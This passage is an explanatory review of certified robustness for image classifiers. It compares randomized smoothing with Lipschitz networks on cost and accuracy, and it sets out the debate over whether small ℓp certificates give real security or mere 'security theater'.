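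On ImageNet, adding data may be a more efficient way to raise certified accuracy than enlarging the network. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' 86-million-parameter network at a radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, reached 41.2%. But the returns from adding data diminish too. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17%, and adding another 17% would take a hundred times the original amount.

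At test time, adversarially trained and Lipschitz networks need one run per image, while smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs to certify one image. If a diffusion model is used as a denoiser, it must also run once for each of these. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing papers therefore certify at most 1,000 test images. The runs use separate noisy copies of the image and don't depend on each other, so many chips can share the work, but this saves time rather than computation.

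*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes an improved denoiser but acknowledges that smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Do small certificates make a system more secure?

Researchers disagree about whether these guarantees are useful in practice. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that they are, because resistance to small ℓp changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses and proofs end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues argued that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

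Cullen and colleagues object mainly that an attacked image can also have a certificate. If an attacker pushes an image well past the decision boundary, the certifier certifies the wrong answer, and a user who sees only the certificate cannot tell this image from a clean one. They conclude that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

Suppose a network's label for a picture is certified within a radius of 0.14. If someone had altered the picture by less than 0.14 beforehand, the original would lie within that radius, so the network would have given it the same label. The certificate therefore proves that no attack smaller than 0.14 changed the label. The label may still be wrong, because the network would have mislabelled the original too or because the attack was larger.

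The more serious problem is that an attacker can exceed the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that current radii are often too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice. A certificate with a radius of 36/255 doesn't even cover a change of one brightness step to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and on ImageNet it covers such a change to less than 1% of the values. An attacker can also rotate the picture, which ℓp certificates hardly address.

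A small radius is easier to justify as a minimum requirement. A network that can be fooled by a change of one brightness step is unfit for a hostile setting, whatever else it resists. But an adversarially trained network might meet the same requirement even if no one can prove that it does.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it and start searching further out. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this would mean hiding the scores as well, because anyone can compute the radius from the top two. Knowing the radius makes attacks outside it quicker to find but can't create an error inside it, so certified accuracy still holds.

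Finally, Cullen and colleagues worry that an organisation that buys a "certified" model may decide it needs no other protection. They accept in principle that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make people complacent. They answer the objection that certificates are still a research tool for specialists by predicting that non-specialists will eventually rely on them. These predictions are plausible but rest mainly on a comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that companies can use as advertising.

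Researchers also disagree about how certain a certificate has to be. Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false. By that standard, their own method, LipNeXt, also has a problem. Its proof assumes exact numbers, but the network trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Murray could certify nothing at that precision on simpler networks. Smoothing's error rate can be stated and reduced by drawing more samples, so it may be easier to accept than a rounding error that nobody has bounded.

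Cullen and colleagues suggest keeping certificates as one signal among several in a wider security process. They also suggest comparing the resources that different methods need on equal terms, and building shared, carefully checked software. Finally, they call for certificates against attacks that ℓp norms describe badly. Brau and colleagues present one for text, in which a single run of a Lipschitz network certifies how many edits an attacker can make to a passage without changing its label.
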